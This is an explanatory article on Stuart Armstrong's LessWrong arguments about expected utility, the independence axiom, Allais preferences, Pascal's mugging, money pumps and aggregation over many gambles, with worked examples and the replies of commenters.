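# Stuart Armstrong on expected utility, the independence axiom and Pascal's mugging

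## Expected utility, the independence axiom and two cases that test them

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher, holds that a rational agent should maximise expected utility in nearly all of its decisions. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Armstrong argued in *In conclusion* (2009) that in a few extreme decisions that come up only once, expected utility is "just another choice, rather than a logical necessity".

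Armstrong comes from Quebec and has an Oxford doctorate in geometry, according to Singularity Weblog's *Stuart Armstrong*. He first set out his case in a series of posts on LessWrong, a rationality forum, starting with "Extreme risks: when not to use expected utility" on 23 October 2009. By 6 November he had added *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, *Money pumping* and a third post, dated 29 October, whose title now begins "Post retracted". *In conclusion* closed the series on 23 November. He returned to the subject in July 2014 with a post on "unlosing agents", and in 2015 with "Anti-Pascaline agent" in March and "Median utility rather than mean?" in September. He wrote the 2009 posts before he joined the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that hired him to work on AI safety in 2011, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024).

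### The four axioms

A lottery, in this literature, is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. To borrow an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a ticket might carry a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for the outcomes that the agent likes better. If the outcomes are x₁ to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and utilities u(x₁) to u(xₙ), the expected utility of the lottery L is

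EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose an agent's utilities are 10 for $100, 14 for $200 and 17 for $300. The ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 14 + 0.3 × 17 = 12.9. An agent that maximises expected utility would swap the ticket for a guaranteed $200, but not for a guaranteed $100.

So far there is no reason why an agent should care about this average and not about, say, the worst outcome or the likeliest one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the best-known reason in 1944. They started from preferences between lotteries and asked what follows if those preferences meet a few conditions. Write A ≻ B when the agent prefers A to B, and A ~ B when it is indifferent. Write pA + (1−p)B for the mixture that gives a chance p of playing lottery A and a chance 1−p of playing lottery B. Versions of the axioms differ slightly; Armstrong's comes to this:

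| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | For all A and B: A ≻ B, B ≻ A or A ~ B |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in circles. | If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. | If A ≻ B ≻ C, there is a p with B ~ pA + (1−p)C |
| Independence | If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a mixture of A with any C to the same mixture of B with C. | If A ≻ B, then tA + (1−t)C ≻ tB + (1−t)C, for every C and every t with 0 < t ≤ 1 |

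The fourth axiom, independence, is the one in dispute. It covers cases where an agent chooses between A and B, but a weighted coin decides whether it gets its choice or gets C instead. The argument for the axiom is that the choice matters only if the agent gets what it chose, so it should choose as it would with no coin and no C.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers A to B exactly when EU(A) is greater than EU(B). The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for one temperature. Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. Independence, for example, holds because the expected utility of tA + (1−t)C is t·EU(A) + (1−t)·EU(C), and that of tB + (1−t)C is t·EU(B) + (1−t)·EU(C). The term in C is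 the same in both, so it doesn't affect which is greater.

The LessWrong post *VNM expected utility theory* points out that the theorem's utilities describe an agent's decisions, not its well-being, and cannot be added up across people. The proof also assumes that the agent knows the probabilities and does not care about the randomising device for its own sake. A parent with one car to give might be indifferent between giving it to their son and giving it to their daughter, but still prefer to toss a coin because that is fair. Read literally, this preference contradicts the theory, which implies that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as either. One fix is to treat "gets the car after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "gets the car".

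### Two kinds of risk aversion

Expected utility allows for caution, at least about money, although people often object that it doesn't. The caution is reflected in the utilities, which continuity lets us define. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $1,000 has a utility of 1, the utility of any sum in between is the chance of $1,000 that the agent considers exactly as good as having that sum for certain. An agent that is indifferent between a certain $100 and a 30% chance of $1,000 thus has u($100) = 0.3.

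This agent is then offered a choice between $100 for certain and a 10% chance of $1,000. Both options pay $100 on average, but their expected utilities are 0.3 and 0.1, so the agent takes the certain $100. This choice violates no axiom. The agent's utility function is concave over these sums, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The first $100 adds 0.3, and the next $900 add only 0.7.

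Risk aversion about utility itself is different from risk aversion about money. Pettigrew, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes someone who would rather have 30 units of a good for certain than a 50% chance of 100 units and a 50% chance of none, even though the gamble has the greater expected utility. If the units measure utility, the gamble averages 50, and the diminishing marginal utility of money cannot explain the refusal because the amounts are already in utility.

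A preference like this need not break independence when it stands alone, but a general rule that produces it usually will. Take an agent that scores each lottery by its average utility minus half its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread around their average. The certain 30 has no spread and scores 30. The gamble has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, so it scores 25, and the agent prefers the certain 30. Next, mix each option half and half with a certain 100:

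- The certain 30 becomes an even chance of 30 or 100. Its average is 65, its standard deviation is 35, and it scores 47.5.
- The gamble becomes a 75% chance of 100 and a 25% chance of nothing. Its average is 75, its standard deviation is about 43.3, and it scores about 53.3.

The agent now prefers the second, although both options were mixed with the same thing in the same proportion. Independence fails because the spread of a mixture depends on all of its outcomes together, so the shared part no longer cancels out. Armstrong uses the term "quasi-utility function" for preferences that start from a utility function but also take account of the shape of the probability distribution.

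Being cautious about utility makes sense only if utility measures something besides choices between lotteries, such as strength of desire or days of happy life. If the numbers come only from those choices, by the procedure that gave $100 its 0.3, they already reflect all of the agent's caution, and the example of the person with the 30 units makes no sense. Philosophers disagree about whether utility measures anything more. Armstrong has to take a side, at least for the sake of argument, because without independence the theorem no longer supplies a utility function. He therefore assumes one at the outset in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, and he rewrote part of the post to stress this assumption after two readers, Peter de Blanc and Nick Hay, raised the point.

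### The Allais preferences

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case against independence in 1953. Varian gives the textbook form in *The Allais paradox*, which has two choices. The first is between a certain 1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million. Many people take the certain 1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 5 million in the second.

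Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality who did much to set the terms of debate on LessWrong, changed the figures to make the arithmetic easier:

| Option | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | certain | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| 1B | 33/34 | $27,000 | about $26,206 |
| 2A | 34% | $24,000 | $8,160 |
| 2B | 33% | $27,000 | $8,910 |

People typically prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. Each preference looks sensible alone. In the first pair, an extra $3,000 seems too little to justify giving up a certain payout. In the second, both options will probably pay nothing and a 33% chance feels much like a 34% chance, so people choose the larger prize.

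But the second pair is equivalent to a 34% chance of playing the first pair and a 66% chance of getting nothing. Choosing 1A then gives a 34% chance of $24,000, which is 2A. Choosing 1B gives a 34% × 33/34 = 33% chance of $27,000, which is 2B. In the axiom's notation, A is 1A, B is 1B, C is "nothing" and t is 0.34, so an agent that prefers 1A to 1B must also prefer 2A to 2B.

No choice of utilities gets round this. A preference for 1A means that

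u($24,000) > (33/34)·u($27,000) + (1/34)·u($0).

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives

0.34·u($24,000) > 0.33·u($27,000) + 0.01·u($0).

Adding 0.66·u($0) to each side, for the 66% chance of not getting to play, makes the left side the expected utility of 2A and the right side that of 2B, so the agent must prefer 2A. Ordinary risk aversion about money therefore cannot make the pattern consistent with expected utility. An expected utility maximiser may pick A both times if it is cautious enough, or B both times if it is bolder, but it will not switch.

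One way to keep both the choices and the axiom is to redescribe the outcomes. Someone who loses on 1B knows that they threw away a certain $24,000, while someone who loses on 2B can reflect that they would probably have lost anyway. If that regret is part of the outcome, "nothing" in the first pair is worse than "nothing" in the second, and the algebra no longer applies. Allais preferred to blame the axiom, while Yudkowsky blamed the people making the choices and argued that anyone with these preferences would pay for trades that cancel out, a form of money pump.

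### Pascal's mugging

The Allais case involves moderate probabilities and ordinary prizes. The second case, which Yudkowsky named in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), involves a tiny probability and enormous stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

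Yudkowsky worried that one could not dismiss the threat as absurdly improbable, because even if one believes it less the more people it involves, its probability may not fall as fast as the stakes rise. He had in mind a reasoner that uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which the starting probability of a hypothesis depends on the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and halves with each extra binary digit. A short program can write down a number like 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Even a probability written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1 would barely reduce 3↑↑↑↑3 when multiplied by it. Yudkowsky asked what an AI built to reason this way would do, and said he had no satisfactory answer.

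The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, turned the threat into an offer and used numbers small enough to write out. In his 2009 dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Blaise Pascal into handing over his wallet. The mugger first offers to pay back more money than he takes, but this doesn't persuade Pascal. Pascal gives him perhaps one chance in a thousand of keeping a promise to pay back ten times the amount, and a much lower chance of paying back two thousand times, since the man probably does not have that much. The mugger then claims magical powers to deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal measures utility in happy days, with no upper limit or risk aversion, so 2,000 days are exactly twice as good as 1,000. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has the powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion,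 or 10⁻¹⁶.

The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal, or 1 util. For an offer of 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) happy days the sum is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ − 1 = 0,

and Pascal has no reason to accept or refuse. The mugger generously raises the offer to 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) days:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99.

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

The argument also works with other figures. If the agent gives the promise a probability p and the wallet is worth c, any reward greater than c/p justifies handing it over. When utility has no upper limit, such a reward always exists. The agent can avoid this only if its probability for the promise shrinks at least roughly as fast as the promised reward grows, and Yudkowsky thought an Occam-style reasoner could not count on that. A bounded utility function, one whose values never pass some finite limit, can also prevent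 it. If no outcome could be worth more than 10¹⁵ utils to Pascal, a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of even the best one would be worth at most 0.1, and he would keep his wallet.

Unlike Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, Pascal's mugging involves only finite quantities. Yudkowsky thought the Wager was easy to answer because for every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who punishes it, and the infinities can be said to cancel. Finite payoffs do not cancel if one side is even slightly more probable, because the difference in probability times 3↑↑↑↑3 is still enormous.

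A concave utility function for money doesn't help either, because Bostrom's mugger offers utils rather than dollars. It does help with an older puzzle, the St Petersburg paradox, in which a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. The player receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible stopping point adds $1 to the average payout, which is therefore infinite, though few people would pay much to play. If extra dollars are worth less and less, the game can have a modest finite expected utility. But if the prizes are in utils, the expected utility is infinite.

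Someone with unbounded utility who accepts Pascal's probabilities and still wants to refuse must therefore be cautious about utility itself. The final offer has an average gain of 99 utils and a standard deviation of about 10 billion. The rule that subtracts half the standard deviation from the average would reject it, but that rule breaks independence. Armstrong favours a penalty on very large standard deviations for such cases, provided the cases are rare.

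## Money pumps and the cost of breaking the axioms

Someone who refuses Pascal's mugger because the offer has an enormous standard deviation violates the independence axiom. In *Money pumping*, posted on 5 November 2009, Armstrong found that a trader who knows an agent's preferences can take money from it repeatedly if those preferences are circular, but only once per lottery if they violate independence.

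### Strong and weak money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that brings an agent back to where it started. The agent accepts each trade because it likes the new position at least as much as the old one. If it strictly prefers the new position in even one trade, the trader can charge a small fee for it, and the agent ends up where it began, minus the fee.

"Where it started" can mean two things. A strong money pump returns both parties to the same assets and lotteries, with no draw in the meantime. The trader can run it again at once and keep charging until the agent runs out of cash or changes its preferences. A weak money pump leaves the agent where it would have been if it had never traded, but a draw may have taken place along the way. The trader can use it only once for each lottery the agent holds, and may never get another opportunity.

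Armstrong illustrates a strong money pump with someone who prefers the film *Twelve Monkeys* to *Akira*, *Akira* to David Attenborough's *Life in the Undergrowth*, and *Life in the Undergrowth* to *Twelve Monkeys*. If he owns *Twelve Monkeys*, he will pay a penny to swap it for *Life in the Undergrowth*, another to swap that for *Akira*, and a third to get *Twelve Monkeys* back. He loses three pennies each time he goes through this cycle.

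### The two theorems

Armstrong's first theorem is that an agent with consistent, complete and continuous preferences is immune to strong money pumps if and only if those preferences are also transitive. By "consistent" he means that the agent reverses a preference only when the circumstances differ, not because someone has reworded the choice.

A strong pump is a loop of trades in which every position is at least as good as the one before and at least one is strictly better. Transitive preferences rule out such a loop, because chaining the other trades together would show that the position before the strict improvement was at least as good as the one after it. If transitivity fails, there are options A, B and C such that A ≽ B and B ≽ C but not A ≽ C. By completeness the agent can compare A and C, so it must prefer C to A. A trader can then move it from C to B, from B to A, and from A back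 to C for a fee.

The second theorem adds transitivity to the assumptions. An agent that meets them all is immune to weak money pumps if and only if its preferences satisfy independence. To prove this, Armstrong restated the axiom in a form that he called Independence II:

The agent prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)D only if it prefers A to B or prefers C to D.

Here a weighted coin decides between two branches, and one package can be better than another only if it is better in at least one branch. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies this condition, because one weighted average can exceed another with the same weights only if at least one of its parts is higher than the matching part. Ordinary independence follows when D is the same lottery as C. Since C cannot be better than itself, mixing A with C can be better than mixing B with C only if A ≻ B.

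Suppose an agent whose preferences satisfy independence holds pB + (1−p)D, and a trader offers to swap it for pA + (1−p)C, which the agent prefers. By Independence II, either A ≻ B or C ≻ D. Say A ≻ B, and the draw gives the agent A. The agent will not trade A back for B, so the trader cannot be sure of returning it to its original position, however many draws follow.

If the agent breaks independence, there are lotteries for which it prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)D, even though A is no better than B and C is no better than D. While it holds pB + (1−p)D, it pays the trader a fee for a binding contract to replace B with A, or D with C, after the draw. After the draw, the trader offers to undo the exchange. The agent agrees, because what it gets back is at least as good, and it ends up with what it would have had anyway, minus the fee.

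### A pump for the Allais preferences

Armstrong based this proof on Yudkowsky's example of exploiting an agent with the Allais preferences. The agent prefers a certain $24,000 (1A) to a 33/34 chance of $27,000 (1B), but prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 (2B) to a 34% chance of $24,000 (2A). It starts with 2A, set up as a first draw that succeeds 34% of the time and then pays $24,000.

1. Before the draw, the trader offers to replace the $24,000 with a 33/34 chance of $27,000 if the draw succeeds. This turns 2A into 2B, and the agent pays a penny for it.
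2. If the draw fails, the agent gets nothing, as it would have done anyway, and is a penny poorer.
3. If the draw succeeds, the agent holds 1B. The trader offers the certain $24,000 instead, and the agent pays another penny. It has the $24,000 it would have had without trading, and is two pennies poorer.

The average loss is 0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 2 = 1.34 pennies. The trader could charge more than a penny if the agent's preferences were strong enough, but would need to find the agent with another 34% ticket to repeat the pump. An agent that breaks independence only in rare cases is therefore at little risk from this pump.

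Whether a trade counts as a money pump also depends on how one describes the agent's situation. In the discussion under his post, Armstrong imagined someone who would rather know they were getting a huge cake tomorrow, or know they were getting a video game, than have an even chance of each. This preference seems to violate independence, but it is ordinary if the person has neither a fridge nor a games console and can buy them only today, because not knowing which prize is coming means buying both. If the uncertainty only makes someone nervous, a trader who charges to remove it might be pumping them or selling them a service. Armstrong thought most people would see it as a service at the time and feel they had been money-pumped afterwards.

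### The retracted post

Neither theorem requires utility to be linear in money. A week earlier, on 29 October, Armstrong had argued in "If you follow expected utility, expect to be money-pumped" that nonlinear utility left an agent open to exploitation. He considered a contract that pays £1 or £2 with equal probability. An agent whose utility is not linear in money will generally value this at something other than £1.50. Armstrong reasoned that he could buy or sell large numbers of these contracts at the agent's price and keep the difference, because the law of large numbers would make each one worth £1.50 to him.

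Yudkowsky replied that a utility function applies to total money, not to changes in it. For example, someone with logarithmic utility and £100 in the bank would value the contract at about £1.4988, and that value would change with their bank balance.

Armstrong tried again with a pair of contracts, one paying £1 if a coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails. Together they are worth exactly £1. He thought a risk-averse agent would price each at less than 50p, so he could sell the agent the pair for £1 and buy the contracts back separately for less than £1 in total.

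A commenter called pengvado worked through an example. The agent has £10 and its utility is the base-10 logarithm of its wealth, so it starts with a utility of 1. It pays £1 for the pair, which leaves it with £9 and a certain £1 to come. Next it sells the heads contract. If y is the cash it then holds, it will have y or y + 1 after the toss, so the lowest acceptable price satisfies

½ log y + ½ log(y + 1) = 1, or y(y + 1) = 100.

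This gives y ≈ £9.51249, so the agent wants £0.51249 for the heads contract. The price is more than £0.50 because the sale leaves the agent exposed to the coin toss. It will then accept £0.48751 for the tails contract, because selling it removes that exposure. The two prices add up to £1, so the agent is back at £10.

A risk-loving agent, by contrast, will keep paying more than £1.50 for the contract, and its money will tend to drain away. But it is buying a tiny chance of a huge fortune, which it considers worth the gamble. The trader can be certain of taking all the agent's money only if the trader has infinite resources to cover a long run of losses. The philosopher Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, discusses a related objection to the whole method, that some infinite series of offers can exploit even agents who conform to expected utility theory.

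Armstrong retracted the post and apologised. He said he had realised his mistake while trying to prove Yudkowsky wrong. He had kept no copy of the argument, but later reconstructed it at the request of another commenter, Wei Dai. He attributed the error to reasoning "like an investor, rather than a utility maximiser".

### Expected cash and Kelly betting

He returned to the investor's point on 13 November, eight days after *Money pumping*, in "Consequences of arbitrage: expected cash". Armstrong asked readers to choose between ¥10,000 for certain and a 50% chance of ¥20,000, and argued that the two must cost the same if people can trade both freely. Suppose one contract pays ¥20,000 on heads and another pays ¥20,000 on tails. Together they guarantee ¥20,000, and since nothing distinguishes heads from tails, each should cost ¥10,000. Anyone who trades at a different price gives money away.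 Armstrong concluded that arbitrage, which is making a riskless profit from inconsistent prices, pushes utility towards being linear in money, at least for small sums that people can trade freely.

This supports a conclusion about prices, which is weaker than one about utility. The agent with £10 and logarithmic utility can sell its heads contract at the market price of 50p and still prefer not to hold a heads contract without the matching tails contract. It gives money away only if it quotes its private valuation when the market offers a better price.

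Even the price is less certain than one would expect from the symmetry. One reader gave the example of a contract that pays out if the summer is sunny. If nearly everyone is better off in a sunny year, few people will want to take the opposite side, and whoever bears the risk will demand compensation. Armstrong replied that pooling many contracts can shrink such risks, but he accepted that this requires a reasonable time scale, roughly independent events and correct probabilities.

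Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, gave a different answer in *Weird Things About Money*. He links to Armstrong for the argument that the axioms apply directly to real money, which would make utility linear in money. That argument matches Armstrong's expected cash post. *Money pumping* does not make it, and its list of incoming links does not include Demski's post.

Demski's answer relies on the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. He imagines an investment that triples the stake half the time and loses it the other half. Someone who maximises expected money stakes everything every time. After ten rounds they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of having 59,049 times what they started with, and otherwise they have nothing, so their average wealth is about 58 times what they started with. A Kelly bettor stakes a quarter of their wealth each time,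 so it grows by half after a win and shrinks by a quarter after a loss. With five wins and five losses they end up with 1.8 times what they started with.

Risk-neutral agents can profit on average by selling insurance to cautious ones, which might suggest that markets reward linear utility. Demski argues that Kelly bettors still come to dominate the market, because the risk-neutral agents' high average depends on increasingly unlikely winning streaks. One commenter objected that this depends on how wealth is compared. Kelly bettors end up richer in most possible futures, but agents that maximise expected money still have more on average across all futures.

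Kelly betting is still consistent with the axioms, because maximising the expected logarithm of money is maximising expected utility with the logarithm as the utility function. Kelly bettors also value small sums almost linearly, especially when they are rich, so Armstrong's conclusion is roughly right for small trades. Demski then asks why anyone should trust money-pump arguments about utility if they fail for money. He tentatively answers that utility is by definition the quantity for which they work.

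### Looking ahead and sticking to a plan

Armstrong ends the proof in *Money pumping* with the caveat that an agent that breaks independence can foresee the pump and compensate for it. The agent with Allais preferences, for example, can foresee that it will swap back to the certain $24,000 if the first draw succeeds. Paying for 2B would therefore only get it 2A minus two pennies, or minus one if the draw fails, so it declines. In that situation it behaves as if it followed independence.

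Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice, and it stops the trades in Armstrong's proof. Gustafsson grants that foresight blocks the standard argument but maintains that he can answer the objection. With a small change to the Allais pump, foresight can itself cost the agent money. The agent starts with 2B and knows that if the first draw succeeds, it will be able to exchange 1B for 1A. It foresees that it will accept, so it effectively holds 2A. Since it prefers 2B, it will pay a penny now to cancel the later offer, even though it could have kept 2B for free by turning the offer down when it came.

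The philosopher Elliott Thornley made the general point in a reply to *On The Independence Axiom*, a recent LessWrong post by Ihor. On the usual definition, an agent has been money-pumped if it knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free. Ihor had written that sophisticated choosers were immune to money pumps, and later added a correction.

Ihor's main defence of breaking independence is resolute choice, which Edward McClennen developed in 1990. A resolute agent chooses the best overall plan at the start and carries it out without reconsidering. It buys 2B for a penny, and if the first draw succeeds it refuses to swap back. It therefore pays only once, for something it wanted, and is not money-pumped.

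Armstrong's proof assumes that after the draw the agent ranks the remaining options as if the other branch had never existed. Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that independence follows if an agent both sticks to its plans and judges each choice only by what is still possible. Resolute agents stick to their plans but don't judge each choice only by what is still possible.

Gustafsson argues against this. In Thornley's summary, a resolute agent either acts against its preferences when the moment comes, which seems irrational, or changes its preferences to fit the plan, which doesn't defend the preferences it started with. Ihor replied that some agents care about whole trajectories from the start, so they do neither. He had in mind ergodicity economics, a programme associated with Ole Peters, in which an agent maximises the growth rate of its wealth over time.

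Other readers doubted that this was an example. One pointed out that when wealth compounds, such an agent makes the same choices as one with logarithmic utility, which satisfies independence. Ihor answered that the two differ when gains add up instead of compounding, because his agent then becomes risk-neutral. He said that changing the shared part of a lottery could therefore reverse its preferences. Another reader asked for a case in which the agent wants to abandon its plan halfway but sticks to it anyway.

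Ihor's reply works for an agent that cares about whole plans. After a successful first draw, such an agent would want to keep its 33/34 chance of $27,000. Someone who would instead take the certain $24,000 at that point, as most people do when offered 1A and 1B on their own, still faces Gustafsson's dilemma.

Thornley also suggested that many Allais choosers break no axiom, since their disappointment can count as part of the outcome. Ihor complained that this makes independence impossible to violate. To distinguish disappointment from a real violation, a commenter proposed giving the prizes to a charity and never telling the chooser what happened. One reader said he would still make the Allais choices because the charity badly needed the first million. That is ordinary risk aversion about money, which cannot explain the pattern by itself.

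Gustafsson himself sees limits to such arguments. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, he finds that one argument for independence needs only minimal assumptions, but the versions strong enough for the standard theorem need notably stronger assumptions.

### Completeness and continuity

Armstrong's theorems assume completeness, but Thornley denies that agents need complete preferences to avoid exploitation. In *There are no coherence theorems*, posted in February 2023, he argues that no theorem establishes the common claim that agents must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing strategies that are worse than others available to them.

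Suppose an agent cannot rank a holiday in Rome against one in Oslo. It prefers Rome with breakfast to Rome without, but has no preference between Oslo and either version of Rome. A trader might persuade it to swap Rome with breakfast for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome without breakfast, leaving it worse off than when it started. The agent can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Like resolute choice, this rule depends on past choices, but it never makes the agent act against a preference, because the agent doesn't prefer Rome without breakfast to Oslo. Gustafsson's case against resolute choice therefore doesn't apply directly to this rule, though he believes there are compelling money-pump arguments for completeness as well.

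*Money-Pump Arguments* offers only something close to a money pump in support of continuity. Consider an agent that maximises the expected number of lives saved and uses expected money only to break ties. It ranks a life saved above $10, and $10 above nothing. Any chance of saving the life, however small, beats the $10, so no mixture of the life and nothing is exactly as good as $10, and continuity fails. But no trader can pump this agent. Every trade it prefers raises the expected number of lives saved, or leaves that number unchanged and raises expected money, so no series of such trades can return it to where it started.

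This agent is a counterexample to Armstrong's later summary of his result, that only the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms keep an agent safe from money pumps. The theorems show only that, given completeness, a trader can exploit violations of transitivity and independence. Armstrong added a note to *Money pumping* saying that violations of independence remain exploitable without continuity. He also told a commenter that one can usually find continuous preferences that match discontinuous ones in virtually all circumstances.

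## Many ordinary choices and a few extreme ones

The money pump against agents that violate independence works only if a trader offers them the right contracts. Armstrong also gave an argument that needs no trader. In *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, he replaced independence with two weaker conditions and proved that an agent facing enough separate gambles must still accept nearly all of the favourable ones.

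### The aggregation theorem

The argument is about adding lotteries, which means holding several at once and totalling the results. The independence axiom is instead about mixing them, so that chance decides which one the agent gets. Armstrong's first post confused the two. Wei Dai asked what the sum of two lotteries was supposed to mean, another reader said the whole post depended on the confusion, and Armstrong promised a clearer post.

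The new version keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity. Write c(μ) for a certain return of μ units of utility. The replacement axioms are:

- **Standard deviation bound.** For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every μ > 0, the agent prefers any lottery with mean μ and standard deviation below δμ to c((1−ε)μ).
- **Not risk loving.** If a lottery has mean μ > 0, the agent does not prefer it to c(μ).

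In plain terms, a lottery whose results cluster tightly enough around their average is almost as good as getting that average for certain. The agent that scores lotteries by their mean minus half their standard deviation satisfies both axioms. For that agent, δ can be 2ε. For example, if the standard deviation is below 2% of the mean, the penalty is below 1% of it.

Suppose the agent will be offered n independent lotteries, each with the same mean β > 0 and a standard deviation below some fixed K. The theorem is that, for any proportion below 100%, the agent must accept at least that proportion of the lotteries if n is large enough.

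1. Let Y be the result of accepting all n lotteries. Its mean is nβ.
2. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent lotteries add up. The variance of Y is therefore less than nK², and its standard deviation is less than K√n.
3. Pick a small ε and take the δ that goes with it. The mean grows with n but the standard deviation only with √n, so once n is greater than (K/βδ)², the standard deviation of Y is below δ times its mean.
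4. By the standard deviation bound, the agent prefers Y to a certain (1−ε)nβ.
5. If the agent refused more than εn of the lotteries, the rest would have a mean below (1−ε)nβ. Because it is not risk loving, it would value them at no more than that mean, and so below Y.

Any plan that refuses more than a fraction ε of the lotteries is therefore worse than accepting everything. Armstrong extended the result to lotteries with different means, provided every mean exceeds some fixed β. The agent must then accept lotteries whose means add up to nearly all of the total on offer.

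Suppose a bet wins £2.50 or loses £1 with equal chance, and utility is linear in pounds. The last column gives the score under the half-standard-deviation rule.

| Bets taken | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0.75 | £1.75 | 2.33 | −£0.125 |
| 100 | £75 | £17.50 | 0.233 | £66.25 |
| 10,000 | £7,500 | £175 | 0.023 | £7,412.50 |

The agent refuses the bet if it will only ever see one, but accepts a hundred. The chance of being behind after a hundred bets is about 1 in 160,000. The theorem guarantees that this agent takes at least 99% of the bets once there are about 13,600, but that is a worst-case figure, and the agent already prefers two bets to none.

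Armstrong applied this to insurance, which on average costs more than it pays out. He concluded that an agent of this kind will probably insure its health but not its household appliances, because small losses even out over a lifetime. A reader suspected that the Allais pump would still work on such an agent. Armstrong answered that an agent expecting many such trades would judge them together and foresee the loss, so a trader could take money from it occasionally but not repeatedly.

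### What the theorem assumes

The agent needs a utility function before it starts, because without one a lottery has no mean or standard deviation. A 99.999% chance of £1 looks almost certain if £1 is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, but the same lottery is very risky if getting nothing is worth minus ten billion. When a reader asked whether Armstrong could restate his axioms using only preferences between lotteries, he replied "Alas no." Changing the unit of utility is harmless because it scales the mean and standard deviation equally, but changing the zero point matters because it shifts the mean without changing the standard deviation.

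The theorem also assumes that utilities add up across gambles. The commenter AlexMennen objected to this assumption in 2015, when Armstrong cited the theorem in an argument with him. If utility depends on total wealth, the value of one bet depends on how the others turned out. Much the same problem undermined the retracted post on expected utility and money pumps. Adding utilities is a fair approximation when the stakes are small relative to the agent's wealth.

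Armstrong measures risk by standard deviation. One reader noted that two lotteries can have the same mean and standard deviation even when only one of them allows large losses, and a loss-averse agent will care about the difference. Armstrong agreed that other measures were possible and said he had used the simplest.

### Why the mugging escapes

Suppose a mugger offers a payoff M with a small probability p, and ignore the price. The mean is pM and the standard deviation is about M√p. For n independent offers they become npM and M√(np), so

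standard deviation ÷ mean ≈ 1/√(np).

For the package to count as narrow, n must exceed about 1/(pδ²). M has cancelled out, so a mugger cannot reduce that number by promising more. With δ at 0.1, it is 10,000 offers for a 1% chance, 100 million for a one-in-a-million chance, and 10¹⁸ for Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶. At one mugging a second, 10¹⁸ offers would take about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

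Combining the mugging with the rest of Pascal's life does not help either. If he can otherwise count on 30,000 happy days, accepting the mugger's final offer raises his average by 99 days and his standard deviation to about 10 billion days.

Even these figures overstate the case for paying, because they treat the muggings as independent. Pascal mostly doubts that anybody has magical powers at all, and every mugger's promise depends on such powers existing. Accepting more offers averages out the luck of individual muggers, but it doesn't reduce this shared uncertainty. If q is the probability that such powers exist, the ratio of spread to mean never falls below about 1/√q, however many offers Pascal accepts. For a q of one in a million, the ratio stays above roughly 1,000.

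### Expected utility as an option

In the post that closed the 2009 series, Armstrong recommended expected utility even for ordinary decisions where no money pump is likely, because it is hard to run two decision theories and keep checking which one applies. But some choices are so rare and so large that neither money pumps nor aggregation constrains them. His examples included a single Pascal's mugging, the St Petersburg game with prizes in utility, the risk to humanity from a rogue AI, and the Lifespan Dilemma, in which someone repeatedly trades a small part of their chance of survival for a vastly longer life until almost no chance is left. Only someone who expected to meet the mugger an astronomical number of times would have to use expected utility.

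Armstrong also gave the example of the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit working on AI risk. He thought that the expected utility of its budget grew much faster than linearly with cash, so maximizing expected utility would mean spending its income on triple-rollover lottery tickets. He was glad that it didn't. Readers were unconvinced that maximizing expected utility would mean this. If the institute needs some fixed sum to succeed, it should do whatever is most likely to raise that sum, and lottery tickets usually don't win.

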